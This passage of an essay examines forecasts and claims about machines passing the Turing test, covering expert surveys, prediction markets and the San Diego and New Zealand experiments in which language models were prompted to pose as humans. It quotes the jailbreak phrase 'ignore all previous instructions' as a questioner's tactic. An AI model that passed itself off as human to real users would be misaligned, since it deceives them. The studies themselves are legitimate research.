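Gray did a similar calculation but didn't trust the answer. He put the brain's storage at no more than 10^14 bytes and its speed at about 10^14 operations per second, which is 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure and only about thirty times the speed of the largest computers of 1999. He told his audience that we should therefore start to see intelligence in supercomputers any day now, then added that he was "just kidding".

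If computers doubled in speed and storage every year, as Gray assumed, the largest would match the brain's speed by about 2004. Personal computers were a million times too slow and had a ten-thousandth of the storage, so they would catch up in storage in about 2012 and in speed in about 2019. Yet Gray predicted only that a machine would pass the test within fifty years, by 2049, and said that existing software and databases were not on track to pass in the next decade. He based the date on computers nearing the storage and power of simple brains. But his figures put even parity with the human brain only five to twenty years away, so most of the fifty years must allow for something other than hardware. He said that we were missing something very fundamental and that radical thinking was needed.

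Gray also thought that counting the genome's base pairs left something out. He reasoned that if one discards the junk, the part that people share with chimpanzees and the part they share with each other, only about a million base pairs distinguish one person from another, few enough to fit on a floppy disk. But he said babies clearly differ by more than a megabyte. Kurzweil had taken the small size of the genome as a sign that engineers could manage the brain's design, while Gray was considering only the much smaller part that varies between people. Since neither of them could say how a genome produces a mind, Gray's conclusion was the safer one.

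Gray's and Kurzweil's dates are closer than they look, because "within fifty years" is a latest date and 2029 falls inside it. The forecasts differ in their tests. Gray asked for a machine that wins the imitation game 30% of the time, while Kurzweil's machine must get through two-hour interviews with judges whom both sides help choose. Kurzweil was therefore forecasting a much harder event, yet he named a year twenty years before Gray's limit.

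Gray did not say why near-parity should lead to a pass within fifty years rather than twenty or a hundred, and it is hard to see how he could have, because nobody can estimate how long it will take to find an idea without knowing what the idea is. He openly called the working of brains and genomes a puzzle and said that "we are clueless what the solution is".

### Kapor and the knowledge that books leave out

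Kapor also objected to the software step, asking where a machine would get the knowledge it needs for the test, even if engineers had made it brain-like. Kurzweil proposed to let it read. Kapor replied that people learn mainly from experience, and that book learning adds to this. Most of what they know about moving, perceiving and feeling is tacit, meaning that they can't fully put it into words and have never written it down. A machine that had scanned a whole library would still lack this tacit knowledge, and a judge could discover that.

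His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A judge may ask about anything in human experience, including what it is like to have a body, live among other people and feel emotions.
2. Most knowledge of these things is tacit, so it isn't in books.
3. A computer has no body, senses or feelings through which to acquire it.
4. A smart judge who is determined to expose the computer will therefore succeed.

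Suppose the judge asks what it is like to pull on a wet jumper. No manual covers this, and most people have never tried to describe it. According to Kapor, anyone who has done it can talk about it in many ways, but the computer has nothing to draw on.

Kurzweil agreed that a body matters, but he thought simulated bodies in virtual environments would be enough and would be easier to build than the brain. He also agreed that responding well to emotion is the most complex thing people do, but he argued that the brain does this too, so whoever reverse-engineers the brain will reproduce it. Kapor had mentioned the endocrine system, which regulates emotion through hormones, and Kurzweil replied that it works slowly and adds only a little complexity. The test measures how convincingly a machine reacts to feelings, so a machine could pass whether or not it felt anything.

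That last reply has held up best, although not in the way he had in mind. Language models have no human body, yet in games of five and fifteen minutes questioners have taken some of them for human as often as they took real people. The second step of Kapor's argument turned out to be the weak one. One person's tacit knowledge may never appear in that person's writing, but millions of people complain about the rain, give each other advice on laundry and describe their childhoods, and each of them reveals a little of it. Kapor was thinking of scanned books, but models also learn from a great deal of casual writing, where such remarks are common.

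The fourth step is harder to judge from those games. Kapor had in mind a clever judge, determined to expose the machine, who would have two hours to ask about "the quintessentially human". Ordinary participants with a few minutes are much weaker opponents. But the results do refute the general claim that a machine can't imitate human experience in conversation without having had any.

Two of Kapor's other arguments are less specific to conversation. He recalled that AI researchers had been too optimistic before. In the 1950s, programs that played draughts and proved geometry theorems raised hopes that soon failed. In the 1980s, investors funded expert systems, programs meant to match specialists in fields such as medicine, and many of the companies collapsed when the systems proved brittle. He also distrusted the metaphor of the brain as a computer. People had earlier compared the brain to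 a telephone switchboard, he wrote, and he expected the newer metaphor to fall out of use too.

The history is a good reason to add years to any enthusiast's date, but we can't tell from it how many. The warning about metaphors is a serious objection to Kurzweil's plan, which requires the brain to be a kind of computer that engineers can copy. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a machine could pass the test, because the machine only has to produce the right text and may do so by methods quite unlike the brain's.

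### French and the film star called Flugly

In 1990, Robert French argued that certain questions would expose any machine that had not lived a human life. A review of the conference volumes *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2* describes his argument and replies to it. French's questioner asks the hidden players to rate from 0 to 10 how good "Flugly" is as the surname of a glamorous film star, how plausible "Flugbloggs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, and how well a banana split would work as a medicine, a pen as a weapon, or a pile of dry leaves as a hiding place.

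Nobody learns the answers to such questions. French held that people draw them from a vast network of unconscious associations, built up over a lifetime in a human body and a particular culture. "Flugly" sounds a bit like "ugly", and most people would give it a low mark without having to think. A machine with a different body would have had different experiences, and so would have different associations. It might get any one rating right, but French concluded that a questioner who asked for enough ratings would always detect it.

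The reviewers replied that Turing let the machine use all sorts of tricks, so it could pose as a foreigner, whose associations would naturally be odd. (The makers of Eugene Goostman similarly presented it as a thirteen-year-old from Ukraine.) The reviewers also argued that most of the questions test common sense, and that a conventional computer with a large enough store of everyday facts might answer them well. Turing had also suggested that a child machine might learn by roaming the countryside with good sense organs. French claimed that only a machine physically just like us would have experiences so close to ours that the test couldn't reveal the difference, but the reviewers said he gave no argument for this.

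Another of French's techniques relied on timing. People recognise a word slightly faster when a related word comes just before it, as when "butter" follows "bread". A questioner could measure this effect in both players and compare the results with those of a sample of people. The reviewers rejected this as against the rules, which let the questioner ask questions but not use measuring instruments. They seem right, because if a stopwatch were allowed, it would be hard to say why a magnetic field detector was not.

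Their most important reply is that Turing predicted only how an average questioner would do in five minutes. Even if some questions could unmask every machine, such a person might not think of them or have time for them to work. Suppose that Ruth, the questioner from the earlier example, starts with no idea which of her partners is the machine, and that each rating she asks for raises the odds of the correct answer by 10%. After ten ratings, about as many as she could fit into five minutes, the odds are 2.6 to 1 and she can be about 72% sure, which is very close to the 70% in Turing's forecast. After a hundred ratings, the odds are nearly 14,000 to 1. So French's argument could be entirely correct and barely affect the forecast for 2000, while making Kurzweil's two-hour interviews very hard for a machine to pass.

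The calculation depends on the 10%, which language models have probably reduced. Human associations leave traces in how people write, though French assumed that a machine could acquire them only through human experience. Novelists don't give glamorous heroines names that sound like "ugly", and people write about banana splits as treats, not cures. A program that learns to predict human text has to pick up many such regularities, including ones that nobody has ever stated as facts.

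A questioner might still exploit the opposite fault, which is answering too typically. People differ in their ratings, and everyone gives some unusual ones. A man who once hid from his brothers under a heap of leaves, for example, may give leaves a 9. Over a hundred questions, a program that always gave the most typical answer would come closer to the average than almost any real person. To pass this version of French's test, it would have to choose one imaginary person's odd tastes and keep to them for the whole interview.

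## Asking experts, crowds and markets for a date

Kurzweil and Gray each worked out a date alone, and both had to guess how long it would take to find the missing ideas. Researchers can instead ask many people for a date and combine their answers, hoping that some of the errors cancel out. The result depends on who answers, how the question describes the event, whether people give one year or a set of probabilities, and how the researchers combine the answers.

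Most surveys cited in debates about the Turing test asked when machines would match people at their jobs or in intelligence generally, not when machines would pass the test. A small survey from 2009 did ask about the test.

### Three early surveys

In 1972, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when a computer would show intelligence "at adult human level". The AI researcher Donald Michie published their answers as a graph. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), he wrote that nobody yet had an objective basis for such predictions, so one could only collect subjective opinions.

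Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the graph's values as 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They label these as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably counts of people. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, wrote that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet proved wrong. That fits these figures, since 44 of the 62 (71%) are for fifty years or more. If they are counts, the median answer was fifty years, or 2022.

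The next poll was held in 2006 at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years since the workshop that founded the field. Participants voted electronically on when machines would first simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 voters, 41% chose more than fifty years and another 41% chose never. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness.

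Another vote on the same day suggests that the wording mattered a lot. Participants also estimated when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Only 14% said never, and 46% chose a date within fifty years, compared with 19% for simulating every aspect of intelligence. The word "every" probably helps explain why so many more people answered "never" to the first question. The difference between knowing how to build a machine and having built it can hardly explain that gap. A machine could pass as human in a text conversation without simulating every aspect of human intelligence, so the poll is poor evidence about the Turing test.

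In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed 21 people about the Turing test at AGI-09, a 2009 conference in Washington for researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent saw a 10% chance of a machine passing the test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median dates for a 50% chance of reaching two other milestones were 2030 for passing a third-grade exam, which nine-year-olds take, and 2045 for Nobel-quality research.

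The respondents disagreed about the order of these milestones. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) quotes one who expected Nobel-level work to be easier than passing the Turing test, making Feigenbaum's point that a machine must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities" to pass. Another thought that a program might pass the school exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a child. The researchers took the median for each milestone separately, so the order of exam, Turing test and Nobel Prize may not be the one most respondents gave.

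The respondents may not all have had the same Turing test in mind either. Some asked which version to consider, and the researchers told them to think of a one-hour test, because chatbots might pass a five-minute one by trickery. The others had to choose for themselves. The group was also probably more optimistic than AI researchers in general, since people who doubt that AGI is achievable have little reason to attend a conference about building it.

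The survey's respondents moved their dates by only a few years when they imagined an extra $100 billion in funding (or $1 billion in some cases, because of a typing error). Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers. Gray had said much the same ten years earlier.

### Human-level AI is a different event

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median date for a 50% chance was 2040, the same as for the Turing test in the 2009 survey, so the two results are easy to confuse.

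Müller and Bostrom thought that a machine able to do most jobs would very likely be able to pass a classic Turing test. If so, a machine would pass the test no later than their date for human-level AI, and might pass it decades earlier. But a machine could also do most jobs before it can pass the test, since it can do people's work well without seeming human. A forecast of human-level AI can't be converted into a forecast for the test without deciding which order is more likely, and the answer may differ between a five-minute test and a two-hour one.

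Müller and Bostrom's result also depended on who replied. They wrote to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in AGI conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited AI authors. About 65% of the AGI participants replied, compared with 10% of the Greek researchers, so AGI participants supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Their median date was 2040, while the other groups' medians were 2048, 2050 and 2050. The average of the four medians, which gives each group equal weight, is 2047.

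Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found a similar effect at three conferences in 2018. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than attendees of the two general AI conferences, and were less uncertain about their dates.

The table lists the surveys by event. The last two entries come from larger surveys of researchers, both of which asked about paid work.

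| Survey | Respondents | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Adult human-level intelligence | Median answer probably 50 years (2022) |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 voters at a conference | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% more than 50 years; 41% never |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 AGI conference participants | Turing test | 50% chance by 2040 |
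| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 responses from four groups | Most human professions | 50% chance by 2040 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 164 conference participants | 99% of the tasks people are paid to do | 50% chance within 50 years (2068) |
| Machine-learning survey, 2019 | 289 published researchers | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 50% chance by 2060 |

### One year or several probabilities

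Someone who says a machine will pass the Turing test in 2040 may mean that 2040 is the most likely year, that a pass by then is as likely as not, or that a pass by then is almost certain. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear how people interpret a request for a single date. The ambiguity could matter a great deal, because the median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance in the 2009 survey were 55 years apart.

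Most later surveys therefore asked for probabilities. Researchers can fix the probability and ask for a year ("By when is there a 50% chance?"), or fix the year and ask for a probability ("How likely is it within twenty years?"). The choice changes people's answers, though it wouldn't if they were perfectly consistent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the 2019 survey, people asked for years gave timelines 57% shorter than people asked for probabilities. If the second group put an event forty years away, the first would put it about seventeen years away. Nobody has shown which wording produces more accurate forecasts.

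Describing the event differently can shift the date even further. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When the question was about every job, the figure was 120 years. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also outperform them at every job. The 75-year gap is much larger than most differences between surveys.

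### Combining three forecasts

Suppose Leila, Marcus and Joan each estimate how likely a machine is to have passed a two-hour Turing test by the end of each of several years. Leila thinks existing systems are nearly good enough, Marcus expects a few more years of work, and Joan believes the test requires ideas nobody has had yet.

| By the end of | Leila | Marcus | Joan | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
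| 2030 | 50% | 25% | 3% | 26% |
| 2035 | 75% | 50% | 4% | 43% |
| 2040 | 85% | 60% | 5% | 50% |
| 2050 | 95% | 75% | 10% | 60% |
| 2085 | 99% | 91% | 50% | 80% |

One method is to average the years in which they reach the same probability. Leila reaches 50% in 2030, Marcus in 2035 and Joan in 2085, so the combined median is:

(2030 + 2035 + 2085) ÷ 3 = 2050

The other method is to average the forecasters' probabilities for each year, as in the last column, and find when the average reaches 50%, which is in 2040. Both methods use the same forecasts, but the dates they give are ten years apart.

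The methods differ most in how they treat Joan's forecast. If she changed her 50% year to 2385, averaging the years would move the combined date from 2050 to 2150, but averaging the probabilities would hardly change it, because she already gave a pass by 2040 only a 5% chance. Even if she cut all her figures for the next few decades to zero, the average probability would reach 50% by about 2042. An answer of "never" would count as zero in an average of probabilities, but it can't be included in an average of years.

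Müller and Bostrom could report a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081 from the same answers because respondents could choose any year up to 5000. One person who switched from 2040 to 5000 would raise the mean by about 18 years but barely change the median. Both figures exclude the seven people who ticked "never" for the 50% question.

A reader commenting on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecast by a group of experienced forecasters, proposed combining differing forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their waiting times. The reader argued that people are about as likely to guess twice the true wait as half of it. Counting from 2026, Leila, Marcus and Joan expect to wait 4, 9 and 59 years. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives about 13 years, or 2039. Samotsvety was forecasting when a machine would pass an adversarial Turing test, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about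 AI timelines?* gives the group's combined odds in January 2023 as 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

Zhang and colleagues first fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. Two numbers describe each curve, one for shape and one for scale, and the researchers took the median of each across all respondents. They chose this method partly because a few extreme answers affect it less than they affect an average. In their data, averaging the probabilities gave almost the same 50% date, but the combined curve rose more gradually. Averaging tends to have this effect when confident people disagree. If Leila is nearly sure of a pass by 2050 and Joan is nearly sure there won't be one, their average is close to an even chance. The fitted curves all eventually reach 100%, so they can't represent someone who thinks the event may never happen.

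### Metaculus

Unlike survey respondents, Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, and the site publishes a combined figure. In May 2020 that figure was a 26% chance that a machine would pass the Kapor–Kurzweil test before 2030, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). By late October 2024 it was 80%. Barnett's question stood at 85% in September and October 2025, with about 525 forecasters. The rise was not entirely steady, since the figure had been about 88% at some point before the autumn of 2024.

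Because the deadline is fixed, progress at the rate forecasters expected can't explain this rise. Their May 2020 estimate would already have allowed for it. They more than tripled the probability, so either machines must have improved faster than expected or the forecasters must have come to think the test was easier.

Metaculus publishes a median forecast date for its harder test, in which expert judges try to unmask the machine. In February 2025, the median was 4 December 2028. By that October, it had moved to 10 May 2029, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of a pass between November 2026 and October 2033. The median could have moved those five months without forecasters becoming more pessimistic, because every month without a pass rules out some of the earliest dates.

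The October 2025 figures for the two tests seem hard to reconcile. A median of May 2029 implies a chance of perhaps 55% that a machine will pass the harder test before 2030, compared with 85% for the bet. The harder test has the more lenient pass mark, so the pass marks can't explain the gap. The gap may be partly because the bet has a final session in 2029, while nobody has to hold the harder test. The groups of forecasters also differed, since only 175 people had answered the question about the harder test.

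A combined forecast can come from far fewer people. The site's median date for a Loebner silver medal was July 2031, based on forecasts from only five people.

Metaculus users have since moved on to forecasting broader events. In October 2026 the Metaculus median was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one. These forecasts are more recent, but like the surveys of human-level AI, they are not about passing the Turing test. The crowd also now includes AIs. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the site's seasonal tournament in September 2026.

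### Why a market moved from 2036 to 2046

On Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the prices serve as probabilities. Manifold's *AGI When?* is a market on the year in which an AI will be able to pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. The expected year in its headline was 2031 in April 2025, 2034 in May 2025, 2036 in March 2026, and 2046 in a copy of the page archived in May 2026.

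The headline year is a mean, which the site calculates by multiplying each year by the probability that traders give it and adding up the results. One trader was puzzled to see an expected year of 2031 when the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 totaled 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. The late years raised the mean, as Joan did in the example. The last option, 2049, also covers every later year and the possibility that no machine ever passes.

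Each percentage point of probability that moves from 2029 to 2049 adds a fifth of a year to the headline. These two mixtures would produce the two readings:

- 65% on 2029 and 35% on 2049 gives 2036.
- 15% on 2029 and 85% on 2049 gives 2046.

A headline figure of 2036 is therefore compatible with a better than even chance of a pass before 2030, whereas 2046 leaves at most a 15% chance. The figure looks late because it is a mean, but traders would still have had to move a lot of probability to shift it by ten years.

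They may not have needed much money to do it. A commenter on the Manifold market had earlier complained that one player could swing the expected year if nobody was ready to push it back. At the time, 2043 cost three times as much as 2042 or 2044, though there was no reason to single it out. Two copies of the page archived on the same day in March 2026 give 2036 and 2038. The May copy lacks several comments that appear in the March ones, so it may show an older state of the market. If so, the headline year did not move from 2036 to 2046 that spring.

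Other prices on the site also make 2046 look like a distortion. In two markets listed on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, traders gave a machine a chance of passing the Kapor–Kurzweil test by the end of 2029 of 52% in one and 55% in the other. The two markets concern practically the same event, so the difference is a sign of how loosely the prices track opinion. The figure was 60% in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which depends on an announcement by the foundation that hosts the bet.

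All three are well below the 85% on Metaculus. Some Manifold traders doubted that anyone would enter a suitable machine, however capable AI became. One sold his shares in early 2026 because he thought someone would first have to bother to run the test, and someone would have to build a leading model that would pass itself off as human, which AI companies train their models not to do. He expected this to delay an answer by years. A low price can therefore come from traders who think machines already have the ability to pass but doubt that a suitable test will happen soon.

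## Deciding whether a machine has passed

Researchers and contest organisers have announced a passed Turing test several times, most prominently in 2014 and 2025. Four things help in judging such an announcement:

1. The set-up, meaning how many players took part, how long they talked, who asked the questions and whether the questioners knew that one player was a machine.
2. The controls, which should show that the questioners could tell a person from a poor imitation, and how often they took real people for machines.
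3. The number of separate verdicts behind the score.
4. The pass mark, and whether the researchers chose it before they saw the results.

### Two early claims

The program PC Therapist did not pass the Turing test when it fooled half the judges at the first Loebner contest in 1991. Its topic was whimsical conversation, where almost any odd reply is acceptable, so the judges could not use irrelevance as a clue. The sample was also too small, since there were only ten judges and the program fooled five of them.

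Eugene Goostman, the imaginary boy from Ukraine, talked to thirty judges for five minutes each at a London contest in 2014, and ten of them took the program for a person. A standard formula shows how far luck could have shifted that score. If a fraction *p* of *n* judges is fooled, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The factor 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to cover the true figure in about 95% of such trials. For Goostman this gives

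1.96 × √(0.333 × 0.667 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.17

The result is therefore 33%, give or take 17 percentage points, so the program's long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 50%. A program that fools a quarter of judges on average would still fool ten or more out of thirty about one time in five. If two of the ten judges who were fooled had decided differently, the score would have been 27%, below the 30% that the organisers took from Turing's forecast. For PC Therapist, the same formula gives a margin of 31 points either way.

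A larger trial would not have supported the claim that Goostman passed, because two-thirds of the judges identified the program after only five minutes. *A Rigorous Turing Test* suggests that the judges tolerated poor conversation because they believed they were talking to a thirteen-year-old.

### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen (2025) made a much stronger claim in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, which they posted in March 2025. The journal PNAS published an expanded version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), in May 2026.

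They ran the same experiment on 126 psychology undergraduates and on 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies. Each participant played eight games, four as questioner and four as the human player. The questioner saw two chat windows side by side, knew that one partner was a machine, and had five minutes to decide which. The programs waited before replying, as a person typing would. A typical conversation had eight messages, so a questioner could ask each partner about four questions.

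Jones and Bergen tested two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with two sets of instructions. In the short version, they told the model to convince the questioner that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. In the "persona" version, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included the 1960s program ELIZA and an older model, GPT-4o, with the short instructions.

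Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five sets of instructions and seven models in an exploratory study. The best performer in such a study usually scores well partly by luck, so they registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the main experiments on new participants.

The table gives each program's win rate. The margins of error apply to the combined figures, which cover 1,023 games in all.

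| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants | Combined | Games | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 | ±5 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 | ±6 |
| LLaMa-3.1, short instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 | ±9 |
| GPT-4.5, short instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 | ±8 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 | ±7 |
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 | ±7 |

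Questioners picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human, over a real person, almost three times out of four. The undergraduates did better than the online participants against every program, though most of them still chose GPT-4.5. They may have had an advantage because they were questioning fellow students and could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus.

The persona made a large difference, so one could object that the credit belongs to the people who wrote its instructions rather than to the model. Jones and Bergen reply that ELIZA also follows instructions that a person wrote, and that a company could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. Their reply seems good enough for deciding whether a machine passed, since GPT-4.5 passed with those instructions and nobody helped it during the games. The objection is stronger against conclusions about the model's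 intelligence. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires.

The questioners used small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were right most often when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model stop imitating a human, but few tried either. Those who did may simply have been better questioners, but a jury trained in these methods might catch many more machines.

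### Why a 50% win rate is hard to prove

If questioners can't tell the machine from the human, the machine should win half its games. Researchers usually test whether its win rate is significantly below 50%, meaning too far below to be plausibly explained by bad luck. If it isn't, they say the machine has passed. But a small experiment can rarely detect a difference, so the fewer games researchers run, the easier it is for the machine to pass.

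Suppose a machine wins 3 games out of 10. Luck could easily explain that, just as it could explain the program's 7 wins out of 10 in the Personal Imitation Game, so by this rule the machine passes. If it wins 30 games out of 100, its win rate is the same, but bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation, so it fails.

In the San Diego results, GPT-4.5 with the short instructions won 42% of its 76 games against online participants, which counts as a pass because it was not significantly below 50%. Among undergraduates, LLaMa-3.1 with the persona won 45% of 108 games. That also counts as a pass, but the margin of error is 9 points, so its long-run win rate could be as low as 36%. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within five points takes about 384 games, and estimating it to within one point takes about 9,600.

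A small experiment can mislead in the other direction too. *A Rigorous Turing Test* describes a three-party test in which questioners identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. The experimenter concluded that the model had a 0.98% probability of passing the Turing test, but that figure is actually the probability that questioners who were only guessing would be right in exactly nine of ten games (10/1,024). Guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation for their success.

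If questioners were bored and picked at random, every program would win about half its games, however bad it was. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. Questioners chose the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they were not all guessing, and the experiment could detect at least a crude imitation.

Some questioners may still have been guessing. If attentive questioners always recognised ELIZA, its 23% win rate would mean about 46% of verdicts were random, since a random verdict favours ELIZA half the time. The real share is probably lower, because many people who chose ELIZA gave reasons, such as "I don't think AI would be so rude."

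Inattentive judges who pick at random pull every score towards 50%. This raises scores that would otherwise be below 50%, but it can't lift a score above 50%. Inattention therefore can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%, but it might partly explain LLaMa-3.1's 45% among undergraduates.

ELIZA is easy to spot, and a questioner who recognises it might miss a subtler program. GPT-4o is a better control because it writes fluently. Questioners still identified it about as often as they identified ELIZA, so they could evidently recognise a modern language model when it had not been given a persona.

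Questioners who couldn't tell the two partners apart would have picked each about half the time, but they picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. They could tell it from a person, but they drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. Someone who knew about the result could choose whichever partner seemed less human and be right in 73% of the same games. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person might regularly win against another. They add that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had pretended to be introverted nineteen-year-olds. Their reply is a reasonable defence of calling this a pass, but the result also suggests that questioners could improve quickly if someone told them after each game whether they had been right.

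### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

The PNAS version adds a third experiment, with fifteen-minute games that the questioner could not end early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the persona to GPT-5 instead. They recruited 205 online participants, who played 396 games. The typical conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as in the earlier experiments.

GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games and LLaMa-3.1 won 56% of its 151, while ELIZA won 17% of its 95. Both language models met the 50% standard. The evidence that GPT-5 did better than the humans is borderline, and much weaker than it was for GPT-4.5.

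*A Rigorous Turing Test* points out that nobody can say whether GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 because of the model or the longer games. LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison because they played games of both lengths. Against online participants, LLaMa-3.1's score fell from 65% to 56% in the longer games, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could be luck, but together they suggest that longer games help questioners somewhat. Within the fifteen-minute games, however, questioners who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

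Fifteen minutes is only an eighth of the two hours that Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on for each interview in their bet. Jones and Bergen recommend tests lasting hours, with experts in AI or psychology as questioners and rewards for correct answers. The newest model in their experiments is GPT-5, which came out in 2025, so the results don't show how well the models of 2026 would do.

### Applying Turing's figure

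Turing forecast that questioners would be right no more than 70% of the time, which in a three-party game means the machine would win at least 30% of the time. Anyone who uses 30% as the pass mark will pass machines that fail the 50% standard.

| Program in the five-minute games | Win rate | Questioners right | Turing's 70% figure | 50% standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% | Meets it | Meets it |
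| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% | Meets it | Meets it |
| LLaMa-3.1, short instructions | 38% | 62% | Meets it | Fails |
| GPT-4.5, short instructions | 36% | 64% | Meets it | Fails |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | Fails | Fails |
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 21% | 79% | Fails | Fails |

The two models with short instructions met Turing's figure only because of the online participants. Against undergraduates they won 26% and 28% of their games, which is too few.

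The 30% mark is also close to ELIZA's score. ELIZA won 20 of its 73 five-minute games against online participants, and two more wins would have taken it just past 30%. A standard that a simple program from the 1960s can nearly meet is a poor test of whether people can tell machines from humans. Turing's figure is the right one for checking his forecast, but a machine should have to meet the 50% standard to count as having passed the test.

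### A test without a time limit

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Sharon Temtsin and three colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Jones and Bergen. They followed Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as they could, so they set no time limit.

The researchers ran the experiment in person at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The questioner sat in one room with two laptops, one for each partner, and the human player sat in another. To give a verdict, the questioner stuck notes reading "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" on the laptops. Nobody took part in more than one game. The researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments because Turing had said in 1952 that the jury should not be experts on machines. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4o, and it posed as a student at the university.

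Questioners identified the model in 36 of 37 games, taking 14 minutes on average. Even allowing for luck, its long-run win rate was unlikely to be above 12%.

Temtsin and colleagues also played the man–woman game from Turing's paper. Questioners were right in 16 of 37 games (43%), so the men won 57%. On Copeland's reading of Turing, a machine has to match that score, and GPT-4-Turbo scored far lower.

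The researchers suggest that time limits may explain why other experiments had more favourable results, but their own data give this little support. The length of a game had no significant effect on whether the questioner was right, and the questioner was right in all of the few machine games that ended within five minutes. Time limits could still matter, since people who choose to stop early have probably made up their minds, while people whose time runs out may not have. An effect of game length would also have been hard to detect with only one mistake in 37 games.

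The model and its instructions may explain more. GPT-4-Turbo won 3% of its games, a far lower rate than ELIZA's in San Diego. Its instructions were to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, while frequently making grammatical errors, a style few students use in chat. Jones and Bergen had found that GPT-4.5's win rate doubled when they gave it a better persona. The New Zealand result is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo could not pass with those instructions, but weak evidence about GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 playing a slangy nineteen-year-old. Comparing the explanations properly would require testing the same model and persona with and without a time limit.

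### Has any test met Turing's terms?

Temtsin and colleagues also claim more broadly that no earlier experiment followed Turing's instructions, and that announcements that a machine has passed are therefore premature. They have four main complaints.

The first objection is that a time limit may push people into simpler questions, and a program can use up the time by writing long replies. In a three-party game, the questioner must also divide the time between two partners. Jones and Bergen answer that five minutes has become the convention, and it is the length Turing used in his forecast. They also capped each message at 300 characters, which limits how much time a program can waste. Their fifteen-minute games were slightly longer than the average game in New Zealand, where questioners had no time limit, but a fifteen-minute limit would have cut off more than a third of the New Zealand games.

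Temtsin and colleagues also object to the 50% benchmark, because Turing compared the machine with a man imitating a woman. In practice, the choice of benchmark makes little difference. If the pass mark were the men's 57%, GPT-4.5 would still pass with 73%, GPT-5 would just pass with 59%, and LLaMa-3.1 would narrowly fail with 56%. The 57% comes from only 37 games, so it has a margin of error of 16 points. The researchers found no significant difference between it and 50%, and said they couldn't recommend one benchmark over the other on this analysis alone.

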